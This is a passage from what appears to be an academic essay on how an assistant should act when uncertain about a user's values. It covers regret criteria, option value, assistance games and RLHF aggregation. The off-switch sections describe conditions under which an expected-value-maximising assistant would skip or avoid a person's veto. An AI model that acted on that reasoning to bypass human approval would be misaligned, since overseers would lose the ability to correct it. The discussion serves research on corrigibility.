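MacAskill and colleagues reply that people make such comparisons all the time. We understand the claim that Laura used to think stealing from big corporations was mildly wrong and now thinks it is outrageous, even though it compares how wrong stealing is under two moral views. The sceptic could answer that stealing has only moved down Laura's ranking of acts, for example below lying. But people also reason about how much is at stake, which a ranking doesn't show. Someone who thinks animals probably have no rights may still avoid factory-farmed chicken, because eating it if animals do have rights would be a much worse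 mistake than avoiding it if they don't.

A determined sceptic can reject the reasoning about chicken too, but would then have to give up many ordinary comparisons. For example, a friend of Ana's might say that losing her late evenings at work would hurt her badly if she loves the job, while keeping them would hurt her only a little if she stays from habit. Most people would understand this and could argue about it. But the friend is relying on how Ana talks about her work and how tired she looks. The sceptic is right that we can't make the comparison from a record of choices, even if we can make it from other evidence.

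If such comparisons have answers, a designer can be uncertain about them. MacAskill and colleagues suggest treating versions of a theory with the same proportions but different stakes as separate theories, each with its own probability. The result can depend on which scores the designer holds fixed. Suppose the right multiplier for the habit scores is equally likely to be 1 or 9. The average is 5, and with an even prior the assistant arranges free evenings. But the designer could equally hold the habit scores fixed and multiply the liking scores by 1 or 1/9, which averages 5/9. Extra work then has an expected score of 2.8, shorter hours 2.3 and free evenings 2, so the assistant arranges extra work. Both calculations use the same beliefs about the ratio, so the designer needs a unit from outside both hypotheses to choose between them.

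### Money, time and health as anchors

An outside anchor is something worth the same under every hypothesis. Agreement about proportions isn't enough to provide one, as MacAskill and colleagues show with two women of the same age, Annie and Betty, whose lives a drug would extend by nine years each. A utilitarian adds up years of life. A prioritarian, who gives more weight to people who have had less, adds up the square root of each person's years. Both say saving two women is twice as good as saving one, but the exchange rate between their units depends on the women's age. If the women are 16, saving one is worth 25 − 16 = 9 to the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 to the prioritarian, so one prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian ones. If they are 64, the gains are 9 and about 0.54, so one prioritarian unit equals about 16.5 utilitarian ones.

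One advantage of money as an anchor is that Ana has the same bank balance under every hypothesis, whereas in willingness-to-pay data from several people, a high offer might only reflect wealth. But $100 is clearly worth more to Ana if she works late for the overtime pay than under the other two hypotheses. Even if $100 is worth the same to her under those two, $10,000 may not be, since she would have less time to spend it if she loves working late. Free time is a worse anchor, because its value to Ana is exactly what differs between the hypotheses.

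Health looks more promising. A migraine probably hurts Ana as much whatever her reason for staying late. Suppose an hour of migraine lowers the score by 2 units. A score of 10 then means that an Ana who likes the work would put up with five hours of migraine to have extra work instead of free evenings. A score of 4 means that an Ana who works from habit would put up with two hours to have free evenings instead of extra work. Multiplying the habit scores by 5 means claiming that she would put up with ten hours. We can't tell from the record of her evenings whether two or ten is right, but people can at least discuss it, and someone who has tried both routines might have a view.

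The answer may not need to be precise. If the five-hour figure is right, then under minimax regret, extra work is best when the habit figure is below 3.5 hours, and shorter hours are best from there up to 20. With an even prior, extra work is best up to about 4.7 hours, and free evenings are best above 6.

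## Asking, leaving the choice open and avoiding irreversible steps

Every criterion so far has chosen an arrangement without first finding out more about Ana. The assistant could also ask her. Suppose she knows whether she likes the work, answers truthfully, and loses $k$ through the interruption. The assistant then makes the best arrangement for her, so she ends up with $10 - k$ if she likes the work and $4 - k$ if she works from habit. The highest price worth paying depends on the criterion:

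| Criterion | Without asking | With asking | Ask if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Worst score 3 | Worst score $4 - k$ | $k < 1$ |
| Expected value, $p = 0.2$ | Expected score 3.2 | Expected score $5.2 - k$ | $k < 2$ |
| Minimax regret, with randomising | Largest expected regret 2.8 | Regret $k$ | $k < 2.8$ |
| Minimax regret, without randomising | Largest regret 4 | Regret $k$ | $k < 4$ |

A perfect answer removes all regret, so a Bayesian should accept a loss from asking of up to the expected regret of the best arrangement. This limit peaks at 2.8 when $p = 0.3$ and falls to 0.1 when $p = 0.01$.

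Maximin can badly undervalue the answer. If Ana's misery lowers all three habit scores by 20, free evenings guarantee her −16 and asking guarantees only $-16 - k$, so maximin rules out asking for any $k > 0$. The answer is as useful to her as before, and the highest $k$ at which the other criteria favor asking is unchanged.

The loss from asking also depends on how long the answer stays useful. If a difficult conversation makes Ana worse off by 50 but settles her next 200 evenings, the loss is 0.25 an evening, which would be acceptable under every criterion in the table.

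### Evidence that separates the hypotheses

A question or an experiment helps only if the two possible Anas would respond to it differently. Amin and Singh proved that a few well-designed experiments are enough to identify the values of an agent that never errs. Their procedure first has the agent choose between two states of the world, for many pairs at once, and keeps the chosen states. Each round halves the candidates for the best state, and a similar search finds the worst. It then has the agent choose between each remaining state and a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent is almost indifferent. For 1,000 states, this takes about ten rounds to find the best, ten to find the worst, and seven to place all the others within 1% of the scale.

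The assistant could also offer Ana a choice between shorter hours for certain and a coin toss that gives her either extra work or a free evening. Shorter hours are worth 3. The toss is worth 5 on average if she likes the work and 2 if she works from habit, so she should choose the toss in the first case and shorter hours in the second. Habit may influence her less in a choice she has never faced, though that is an assumption about how her habit works.

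Experimenters can rarely redesign someone's life so freely. Amin and Singh also tested a program that could only add walls to a maze. In each round, it searched for the maze that would rule out the largest share of the remaining reward functions, whatever the agent did. After 25 mazes, its largest error on any square was about 0.27, where the best square was worth 10. With randomly drawn mazes, the largest error was at least 0.97.

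Choices under uncertainty can reveal trade-offs that easy choices hide. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, consider a doctor who decides whether to treat patients for a heart attack. If the diagnosis were always certain, every competent doctor would treat the same patients, and nobody could learn how a doctor weighs one mistake against the other. But suppose a doctor treats everyone whose probability of a heart attack is at least 20%. She must then regard missing a heart attack as four times as bad as treating someone who isn't having one. An observer can locate her threshold to within $\varepsilon$, with probability $1 - \delta$, from

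$$m \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{p_c\,\varepsilon}$$

decisions, where $p_c$ measures how many of her cases fall near the threshold. If the cases are spread evenly from 0 to 1, then $p_c = 1$ and 74 decisions are enough to find it to within 0.05 with 95% confidence.

The method still works with some systematic mistakes, such as a doctor looking only at blood pressure and heart rate. Under further conditions, the observer doesn't need to know which data she ignores. But if the observer assumes only that her decisions are close to optimal, even unlimited data may not settle the threshold. The results also require that she minimises expected loss and that the observer knows the probabilities. The method would fail if Ana stayed late however likely it was that there would be nothing to do, because she would look like someone who can't bear to miss any work, even if she stayed only out of habit.

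An assistant can stop making serious mistakes long before it knows everything Ana wants. Regan and Boutilier (2009) use this idea to choose questions in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*. Their program starts with a lower and an upper bound for each reward and asks yes-or-no questions, such as whether a reward is at least 5. A person can answer by choosing between a certain outcome and a gamble. Before each question, the program calculates the policy with the smallest maximum regret and the rival policy that maximizes that regret. It then asks about a reward that has a wide range and often affects the result of one of these two policies. Each answer halves the range.

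Suppose the assistant knew only that extra work is worth between 0 and 10 to Ana, free evenings between 0 and 4, and shorter hours exactly 3. It would ask whether extra work is worth at least 5. If she says yes, extra work is the best arrangement whatever the exact values are, and the assistant can stop asking. If she says no, shorter hours have a maximum regret of 2, and the assistant can decide whether another question is worthwhile.

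Regan and Boutilier tested the program on 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each. On average it found a policy with no possible regret in fewer than 100 questions, and at that point the ranges of the rewards still had 67.8% of their original total width. A simpler program that always asked about the widest range reduced the width to 15.6%, but its regret fell more slowly. In a larger problem about allocating computing resources between servers, the regret-based program asked about only 12% of the rewards. The simulated users always answered correctly, and Regan and Boutilier left noisy answers to future work.

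### Assistance games

In an assistance game, asking, watching and acting are parts of one problem. A person and an assistant share a reward function, but only the person knows it, and the assistant learns about it from what she does. Her actions therefore affect the reward directly and also give the assistant information about it. If Ana wanted free evenings, she could leave at five on a busy day just to show the assistant that.

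Researchers have studied such games for about ten years, but until recently nobody had an efficient learning method with a proven guarantee. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) provides one for a game with $T$ rounds. In each round, the person sees her current preference and acts, the assistant sees her action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. The benchmark is the best fixed pair of policies, one for the person and one for the assistant, chosen in hindsight.

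Together, the two methods earn at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of what that pair would earn, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$. The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks, but halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If the person and the assistant agree on a code beforehand, the total shortfall grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, and halving the average takes four times as many rounds. No efficient method can guarantee a larger fraction than $1 - 1/e$ unless RP and NP, two classes of computational problem, are the same.

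Two of the assumptions are hard to meet in Ana's case. The first is that the assistant sees the reward after every round, which would reveal Ana's motives after one or two evenings. The second is that the person follows her half of the method, including giving the signals that help the assistant learn, so the method doesn't apply to someone who works from habit.

The guarantee also requires that preferences don't depend on what the assistant does. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that it fails if preferences can respond to earlier rounds. Suppose there are three possible preferences, the person can send only two signals, and the pair earns 1 whenever the assistant identifies the preference correctly. A fixed code chosen with hindsight to ignore the rarest preference would succeed in at least two-thirds of rounds. But an adversary who has seen the history can always pick a preference that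 the assistant will identify at most half the time. Compared with the fixed code, the pair loses an average of at least $2/3 - 1/2 = 1/6$ per round, however long they play. Ana isn't trying to defeat her assistant, so her loss might be smaller. Still, people get used to their routines, and her taste for free evenings may depend on how many the assistant has already given her.

### Answers are behaviour too

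The figures at the start of this section depend on Ana telling the truth. But answering is a behaviour, so the assistant needs a behavioural model to interpret her answer, just as it does for her late evenings. Suppose that if she likes the work she always says so, but if she works from habit there is a 50% chance that she says she likes it, perhaps because she has never thought about it. With $p = 0.2$, an answer of "I like it" raises the probability that she likes the work only to 1/3. The assistant then arranges extra work, and its overall expected regret falls from 2 to 1.6. Asking therefore reduces expected regret by 0.4, compared with 2 when she was sure to tell the truth. If she would say she likes the work in either case, asking does not reduce expected regret at all.

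Somebody also has to supply the 50%, because Ana's answers alone can't determine it. The reversed Ana, who always picks what she likes least, would presumably answer wrongly too. Answers are useful because we usually assume that people who like their work are more likely to say so than people who don't. Most of us would accept this normative assumption, which is much weaker than assuming that people always do what is best for them.

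The form of a question can produce misleading answers. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, discuss people who must choose between two options they can't compare. They may choose at random and reverse themselves the next time, so a program that assumes they always have a preference would misclassify them as irrational. Letting them answer "I can't compare these" would avoid that mistake. Laidlaw and Russell add that people may judge abstract descriptions differently from things they have experienced, which is a reason to let Ana try a free evening before asking her about it.

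People may also reject a good proposal because they can't tell whether it is good. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, study assistants that suggest changes to a design, such as a piece of code, which a person accepts or rejects. In their model,

$$P(\text{accept}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\kappa[\Delta V - \rho\,g(d)]}}.$$

Here $\Delta V$ is how much the change would improve the design by her own values, $d$ is how far it is from the current design, and $g(d)$ grows with that distance. $\rho$ measures how hard she finds it to evaluate large changes, and $\kappa$ measures how decisively she responds. If $g(d) = d^2$, $\rho = 0.3$ and $\kappa = 1$, she accepts an improvement of 3 at distance 2 about 86% of the time, but an equal improvement at distance 4 only 14% of the time. An assistant that ignored the difficulty of evaluation would conclude from the second figure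 that she dislikes the change.

Zhu and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, she will probably reject the proposal that reveals most about this cost. In their example, she is equally likely to accept or reject a change at distance 2, but the most informative distance is about 3, where she accepts roughly one time in six. An assistant that seeks only approval would never make that proposal.

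One planner tested in simulation looks two steps ahead and considers what it would learn from each response. When large changes were hard to evaluate, it reached the user's goal in 51.5% of runs, compared with 21.5% for a similar planner that looked one step ahead. It had no advantage when large changes were easy to evaluate. The simulated users followed the formula exactly, which real people won't, and the right measure of distance probably differs between tasks.

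### Leaving the choice to Ana

If the assistant can't ask, it could act only where all the remaining hypotheses agree. It would back up Ana's files but leave her evenings alone, because the three arrangements rank in opposite orders under the two hypotheses. This unanimity rule needs neither probabilities nor a common scale, but one odd hypothesis can block any action. If the feasible set includes the hypothesis that Ana hates having copies of her files, the assistant can't make the backup.

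In 2009, the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a related rule for judging welfare when people choose inconsistently. Roughly, one option counts as better than another if people never choose the second when the first is available. Ana's choices are consistent, so this rule would rank extra work first unless someone had already excluded her habitual choices as mistakes. The rule requires her choices to agree, but the assistant's problem is that the explanations for those choices conflict.

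If the assistant leaves Ana's evenings alone, she works late. Doing nothing has the same result as arranging extra work, with a regret of 0 if she likes the work and 4 if she works from habit. If she works from habit, the regret over 200 evenings adds up to 800. A doctor who followed the unanimity rule would treat a patient for a heart attack only if the diagnosis were certain. Whether inaction is safe depends on what happens without the assistant, so a designer has to include doing nothing in the table of regrets with the other options.

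A less restrictive rule gives the person a menu of acceptable actions. Song and Marrero (2026), in *Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty*, look for menus that limit her loss under every plausible model of the world, where a model specifies both the rewards and how actions lead to outcomes. A set of menus $\Pi$ is acceptable if, in every situation $s$,

$$\max_{M}\Big[V^*_M(s) - \min_{\pi \in \Pi} V^\pi_M(s)\Big] \le \Delta.$$

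$V^*_M(s)$ is the highest possible total reward under model $M$, and the minimum covers every way of choosing from the menus over time. For one of Ana's evenings, no menu satisfies a loss limit $\Delta$ below 4. A limit of 4 allows only extra work, a limit of 7 also allows shorter hours, and a limit of 10 allows all three.

The limit holds even if the person always picks the worst item, so the designer doesn't have to assume that she chooses well. It also covers repeated choices, where small losses add up: ten losses of 0.1 make a loss of 1. But if Ana works from habit, she will choose extra work from any menu that includes it, so the menu caps her loss at 4 but doesn't reduce it.

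Checking menus is difficult because finding a model that breaks the limit is NP-hard when every reward and probability can vary independently, even if each menu has only one item. Song and Marrero therefore calculate an upper bound on the loss. They start from menus that pass and add actions one at a time while the bound stays within the limit. This method is safe, but it can reject acceptable menus.

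They applied the method to about 32 million American adults for whom more than one treatment for high blood pressure was admissible. With a limit of 0.03 quality-adjusted life-years, or about 11 days in full health, the method found alternatives for 93.6% of them. Menus that ignored the uncertainty in blood pressure and cholesterol forecasts met the limit for only 0.2%. These figures are encouraging for medicine, but the uncertainty here was about patients' bodies, and everyone's outcomes were measured on the same scale. Menus could be much smaller if the designer were also unsure what the patients valued.

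### Errors that can be undone

Suppose Ana's employer offers her extra work only on a two-year contract, while the other arrangements can change after a year. Suppose also that the assistant will find out at the end of the first year whether she likes the work. The scores below cover both years, with the original numbers now standing for a year instead of an evening:

| First-year arrangement | Ana likes the work | Ana works from habit | Expected score, $p = 0.4$ | Largest regret |
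|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra work, fixed for two years | 20 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Free evenings, then the best arrangement | 10 | 8 | 8.8 | 10 |
| Shorter hours, then the best arrangement | 13 | 7 | 9.4 | 7 |

In a single year, both expected value at $p = 0.4$ and minimax regret favour extra work. Here, Ana cannot leave the contract after a year, and both favour shorter hours because that choice leaves the assistant free to use what it learns. The probability at which extra work becomes the best choice rises from 0.3 to 0.5. If Ana could leave after a year, extra work's expected score would rise from 8 to 10.4, its largest regret would be 4, and it would be best again. The increase of 2.4 is the value of being able to leave.

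Economists call the value of keeping a choice open option value. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the argument in 1974 about developing natural areas, where a planner who builds now can't restore the land after learning what it was worth. The argument doesn't depend on disliking risk, since the expected scores above treat gains and losses alike.

Option value depends on learning something in time. If the first year brings only more late evenings, the assistant will learn nothing, and keeping its options open won't benefit Ana. With no new information, extra work for two years has an expected score of 8 and shorter hours only 6. A designer who postpones a decision should therefore be able to name the evidence that will arrive. Waiting can also be irreversible, because job offers expire and Ana can't get back a year of evenings.

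Some errors are easier to discover than others. If Ana likes the work and the assistant gives her a free evening, she will probably complain the next day, so she loses 10 only once. If she works from habit and the assistant arranges extra work, she may never complain, and she loses 4 every evening. After three evenings she has lost 12, more than she would have lost from the first mistake. This is a good reason to try a free evening, even though extra work has the smaller maximum regret for one evening. However, the assistant learns nothing from the trial if habit would also make her complain about a free evening.

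### When the person lacks the facts

Another way to keep errors correctable is to let the person veto what the assistant proposes. In the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, an assistant can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for a person to approve the action or switch the assistant off. Suppose Ana usually works late, and her assistant is considering keeping her evenings free instead. The change is worth −10 if she likes the work and 4 if she works from habit. If the probability that she likes the work is $p = 0.2$, acting at once has an expected value of 1.2, and switching off has a value of 0. If Ana vetoes the change exactly when it would be bad for her, waiting is worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. The gain of 2 over acting at once equals the value of a truthful answer about whether she likes the work, because this kind of veto works like a question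 with no penalty for asking.

If Ana works from habit, she may also veto the change from habit. Once the chance of this exceeds 62.5%, waiting is worth less than 1.2, and an assistant that only maximised her expected score would go ahead without her. Benavoli and colleagues prove that an assistant will remain under the supervision of a boundedly rational person only if it models its own uncertainty about what that person wants. An assistant that was certain Ana works from habit would treat any veto from her as a mistake.

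Deferring can also fail when the person is perfectly rational. Garber, Subramani and colleagues, in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, study cases where each side knows something the other doesn't. In their main example, a woman wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has written code for one of the versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

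| Her system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, she can't infer from its waiting which version the code is for. The code is worth −1 on average if she has version 1.0, so she refuses, and 2 on average if she has version 2.0, so she approves. The expected value is 1. The best plan is for the assistant to run code for version 1.0 without asking and to wait only when the code is for version 2.0. She then knows from a request that the code is for version 2.0, and she approves only if she has that version. This raises the expected value to 1.75.

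Always deferring is an optimal plan if the assistant knows nothing relevant that the person doesn't. Garber and colleagues prove that in other cases, giving the person more information, or the assistant less, can even make the best plan defer less often. The results assume that asking for approval carries no penalty, and a penalty for each request would be another reason to act without asking. A designer could still require approval every time and accept a payoff of 1 instead of 1.75, because a person who can always say no is also protected against faults that the game leaves out.

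Ana's assistant may know the details of a job offer, while Ana knows what she wants from a job. If the assistant could tell her everything relevant, she could safely make the decision herself. Limited communication doesn't always help, since Garber and colleagues show that adding it can lead an assistant to defer less. A complete report might not help either, if it is so long that Ana turns down the job to avoid reading it.

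## Whose values may be misread, and who may decide

Suppose 100 people use the same assistant, and all of them work late every evening, as Ana does. Eighty like the work and 20 work from habit. Their records look the same, so the assistant makes the same arrangement for everyone. Extra work has the highest average score, at 8, compared with 3 for shorter hours and 0.8 for free evenings, but the 20 who work from habit get nothing from it.

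If Ana is the only user and there is an 80% chance that she likes the work, the designer doesn't know whether the assistant will fail her. With 100 users, 80 of whom like the work, the designer knows in advance that the assistant will fail the same 20 people every evening. The average of 8 doesn't show this, because it would be the same if every user had one bad evening in five.

### Hidden context

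Companies that train language models on people's comparisons face the same problem. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's feedback but isn't an input to the reward model. One example is the identity of the person giving feedback, because developers usually pool everyone's comparisons. They imagine a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, 80% of whom come from high-income families. Most customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This saves most students a little reading, but some poorer students may never find out how they could afford college.

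Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard training ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. If the 100 users compared the three arrangements without mistakes, extra work would win 80% of its comparisons, shorter hours 50% and free evenings 20%. If extra work made the 20 seriously ill, and its score for them fell from 0 to −100, its average score would fall from 8 to −12. It would still win, because those 20 already ranked it last and every comparison would come out as before.

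Pooling is sometimes harmless. If people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same pattern for every answer, the Borda ranking normally matches the ranking by average utility. But no method that uses only comparisons can always find the ranking by average utility.

A developer can at least detect hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer instead of one score. They used a dataset in which some people had judged answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. In one version of the method, the answer explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. A wide range shows that people disagree about an answer, but it doesn't identify who disagrees or whose view should count.

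Pooling can also favour an answer that hardly anyone wants. In an example from Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, a third of users strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones:

| Length | Prefer long | Prefer short | Prefer medium | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
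| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

Under the Boltzmann rule with $\beta = 1$, medium summaries win 50.3% of their comparisons, so training ranks them first even though they have the lowest average. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* also gives a case where the winner between two answers depends on how often a third appears in the data. Raising that frequency from 2% to 4% reverses the result, and collecting more data does not prevent this.

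### What anonymous training can recover

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) show in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that a model trained on anonymous comparisons affects each person's average welfare exactly as if, for each question, someone had picked a labeller at random and followed that labeller's choice. The result assumes that everyone's utility is a weighted sum of the same known features, and that the model gets the same mix of questions in use as in training.

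A model that varies its answers according to the probabilities it has learned would arrange extra work rather than free evenings 80% of the time. The 80 would average 8 each and the 20 would average 0.8 each, so the overall average would be 6.56. A model that always gave its top-scoring answer would arrange extra work every evening.

The result depends only on the share of labellers who choose each answer. If everyone counts equally, at most one set of learned preferences can reproduce those shares exactly, and the developer can't reach a different one by asking the same questions more or less often. But if the developer knows who gave each label and can weight people differently on different questions, training can recover any weighted average of their preferences, including the equally weighted average, which training on anonymous labels generally misses.

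The labels can be anonymous. Shirali and colleagues show that training improves if the developer knows only that the same person supplied a pair of labels. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) uses anonymous feedback to learn the main ways in which people's preferences differ, then constructs a reward function for each new user from their answers to a few questions.

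Personalising in this way would be the best solution for the 100 users if the assistant could tell the two groups apart. Each user would get the right arrangement, and the average would rise to 8.8. But people who work from habit may also answer from habit, and the assistant would then group them with the 80.

### Losing average welfare

Even a developer who cares only about users' average utility can't reliably maximise it using comparisons. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the trained model achieves. A distortion of 2 means users might get, on average, only half the utility that was possible.

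Suppose 20 users value answer $x$ at 1 and answer $y$ at 0, while 80 users value $y$ at 0.2 and $x$ at 0. Answer $x$ has the higher average value, 0.2 compared with 0.16 for $y$. Under the Boltzmann rule with $\beta = 5$, the 20 users choose $x$ 99% of the time and the 80 choose $y$ 73% of the time, so $y$ wins 59% of all comparisons. If training selects $y$, users get an average value of 0.16, and $x$ would have given them 1.25 times as much.

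Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

This limit is about 1.08 for $\beta = 1$, 2.5 for $\beta = 5$ and 5 for $\beta = 10$. It rises as people choose more reliably, because reliable choices show which answer someone prefers but not how strongly. Nash learning from human feedback, whose target is a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats on average, achieves the limit. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method, has a distortion at least about twice as large. When the developer also keeps the trained model close to the original, its distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$.

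That last result may have alarmed people more than it should have. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney, Haghtalab and colleagues trace the exponential growth to a mismatch between the answers people compared and those the original model tends to give. Without that mismatch, a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards comes within a constant factor of the best possible distortion.

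Distortion can be low for a whole population even when some of its members get a bad result. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give a method that achieves the same distortion limit for every group on a list at once, even when the groups overlap. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

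The method needs to know which groups each user belongs to. Brodkey and colleagues also prove that the method can't improve on the worst case if what the assistant can observe about users is unrelated to what they want. For example, if the designer lists departments as groups and every department has the same 80/20 mix, each department gets its guarantee, but the people who work from habit still get nothing.

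### Averages, the worst-off and guaranteed minimums

A designer who can't tell the two groups apart has to decide how much to give up for the 20. If the assistant can divide evenings between arrangements, the main criteria lead to these results:

| Criterion | Arrangement | Each of the 80 | Each of the 20 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | Extra work every evening | 10 | 0 | 8 |
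| Highest average, with at least 1 for everyone | Extra work two evenings in three, otherwise shorter hours | 7.67 | 1 | 6.33 |
| Highest average, with at least 2 for everyone | Extra work one evening in three, otherwise shorter hours | 5.33 | 2 | 4.67 |
| Best result for the worst-off group | Shorter hours every evening | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The objection to maximising the average is that it lets the 80 gain at the permanent expense of the 20. Its defenders can reply that any other choice lowers total welfare.

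Protecting the worst-off group can let very few people decide for everyone. If only one user in 100 worked from habit, this criterion would still require shorter hours. The other 99 would each lose 7 an evening, 693 in total, so that one person could gain 3.

Like maximin, this criterion depends on a constant that people's choices don't reveal. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of people's rewards ranks answers the same way under every reward function that fits their preferences. Protecting the worst-off therefore requires further assumptions. The average is a weighted sum, but anonymous comparisons can't identify it in general.

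A guaranteed minimum is a compromise between these criteria, and its weak point is the choice of minimum. In the table, each additional unit guaranteed to the 20 lowers the average by 1.67. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that setting a minimum is equivalent to giving extra weight to the people it protects. Here, the designer in effect gives each of the 20 about nine times as much weight as each of the 80. Someone who considers a guarantee of 1 modest might hesitate to defend that ratio.

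*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) studies how to train a model for a main population while guaranteeing a minimum average reward to a protected group. The paper points out that this requires preferences from an identified group, a justified threshold and a fixed zero point for the rewards. Guaranteeing a minimum gain over the original model removes the need for a zero point, but it is a different guarantee, since the original model may have served the group badly. Both guarantees cover an average over many prompts, so the model could still fail the group on the prompts that matter most to that group.

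Wojtowicz and colleagues used the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared language models' answers to measure what effect minimums would have. Both maximising average welfare and ordinary RLHF left some of these people worse off than if the model had picked answers at random. Minimums prevented this but lowered average welfare, mainly because a few people's preferences conflicted with everyone else's.

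### Why evidence doesn't choose the error

A designer might hope to avoid these choices by simply following the evidence. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that even scientists can't do this. A scientist needs to be surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective, because the first mistake would be far worse. For an assistant, the argument runs:

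1. The assistant has to do something, and leaving people alone counts as doing something.
2. Its evidence doesn't prove any value hypothesis, so it may be acting on a false one.
3. How sure it should be before acting on a hypothesis depends on how bad that mistake would be compared with the opposite one.
4. Evidence about which hypothesis is true doesn't establish how bad each mistake would be.
5. Whoever decides how sure the assistant must be is therefore making a value judgement about which mistakes to accept.

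Because of the third premise, expected value could favour extra work even when habit was the more likely explanation for Ana's evenings. Acting on the more probable hypothesis isn't neutral either, because it treats the two mistakes as equally bad.

The fourth premise is easier to dispute in value learning than in Rudner's examples. How much Ana would lose from each mistake is a fact about her, and better evidence could reveal some of it. But comparing a loss of 4 under one hypothesis with a loss of 10 under another requires a common scale, which her choices don't provide. And with 100 users, the designer could know every user's losses completely and still not know how much the 80 should give up for the 20.

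In 2000, Heather Douglas extended the argument to choices scientists make before they reach a conclusion. In studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, pathologists disagreed about which liver slides showed tumours. Counting a borderline slide as a tumour risks unnecessary regulation, and not counting it risks missing a danger.

People who prepare training data make similar choices. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed highly inconsistent annotators from their data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority's judgement about harm reversed for 18.6% of prompts. Such filtering changes which answers a model will learn to avoid, even if the developer sees it as routine cleaning.

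### Reporting probabilities instead

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable each one is and leave the decision to whoever has to act. The same finding may guide many decisions with different stakes, so no single standard of proof would suit them all. Rudner had anticipated this reply and argued that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is correct. Jeffrey's supporters can answer that being 80% confident of something isn't the same as accepting a second claim about one's confidence.

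Jeffrey's reply leaves the value judgement to the person who acts rather than the scientist. This works for an assistant that only gives advice. It could tell Ana that about 80% of people with records like hers enjoy the work, and let her plan her own evenings. But an assistant that makes the arrangements both estimates the probability and acts on it, so it has to make the value judgement itself. The same 80% could lead it to arrange extra work or shorter hours, depending on how it weighs the possible losses.

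A designer can still use part of the reply. One component of the assistant can estimate the probabilities, while a separate table lists how much each mistake counts. People can then argue about the table without disputing the estimates, and someone other than the developer can fill it in. But as Douglas's argument suggests, this separation won't remove every value judgement from the estimates.

### Asking Ana which errors she accepts

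Ana is the obvious person to fill in the table. She might say that she would much rather work an unnecessary evening than miss one she would have enjoyed. But her answer is also behaviour, and it may come from the same habit that keeps her at her desk. The assistant could ask her how cautious to be about misreading that answer, but it would have to interpret her reply too.

Ghafouri and colleagues cite sixty years of behavioural research showing that people often answer questions without holding a genuine opinion, or form a preference on the spot based on how someone asks. They report that this is common for the value judgements that matter most in training AI. Few people have considered whether they want an assistant to minimise their largest regret or to raise their worst outcome, so Ana's answer might change with the wording of the question.

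Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, argues that a higher-level procedure can't end this kind of regress, because it also depends on a choice about what to consider. The argument concerns statistics in general, but it fits the assistant's problem because a rule for choosing between criteria is another criterion.

The regress can still stop early in practice. Suppose the assistant can't tell whether Ana wants it to maximise her expected score or minimise her largest regret. If extra work is best by both criteria, it doesn't need to know. But if she might instead want to make the worst possible outcome as good as possible, which would mean shorter hours, the assistant does need to know. If it can't find out, somebody has to decide what it does, and they can't derive that decision from what Ana wants.

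### Users, developers and public processes

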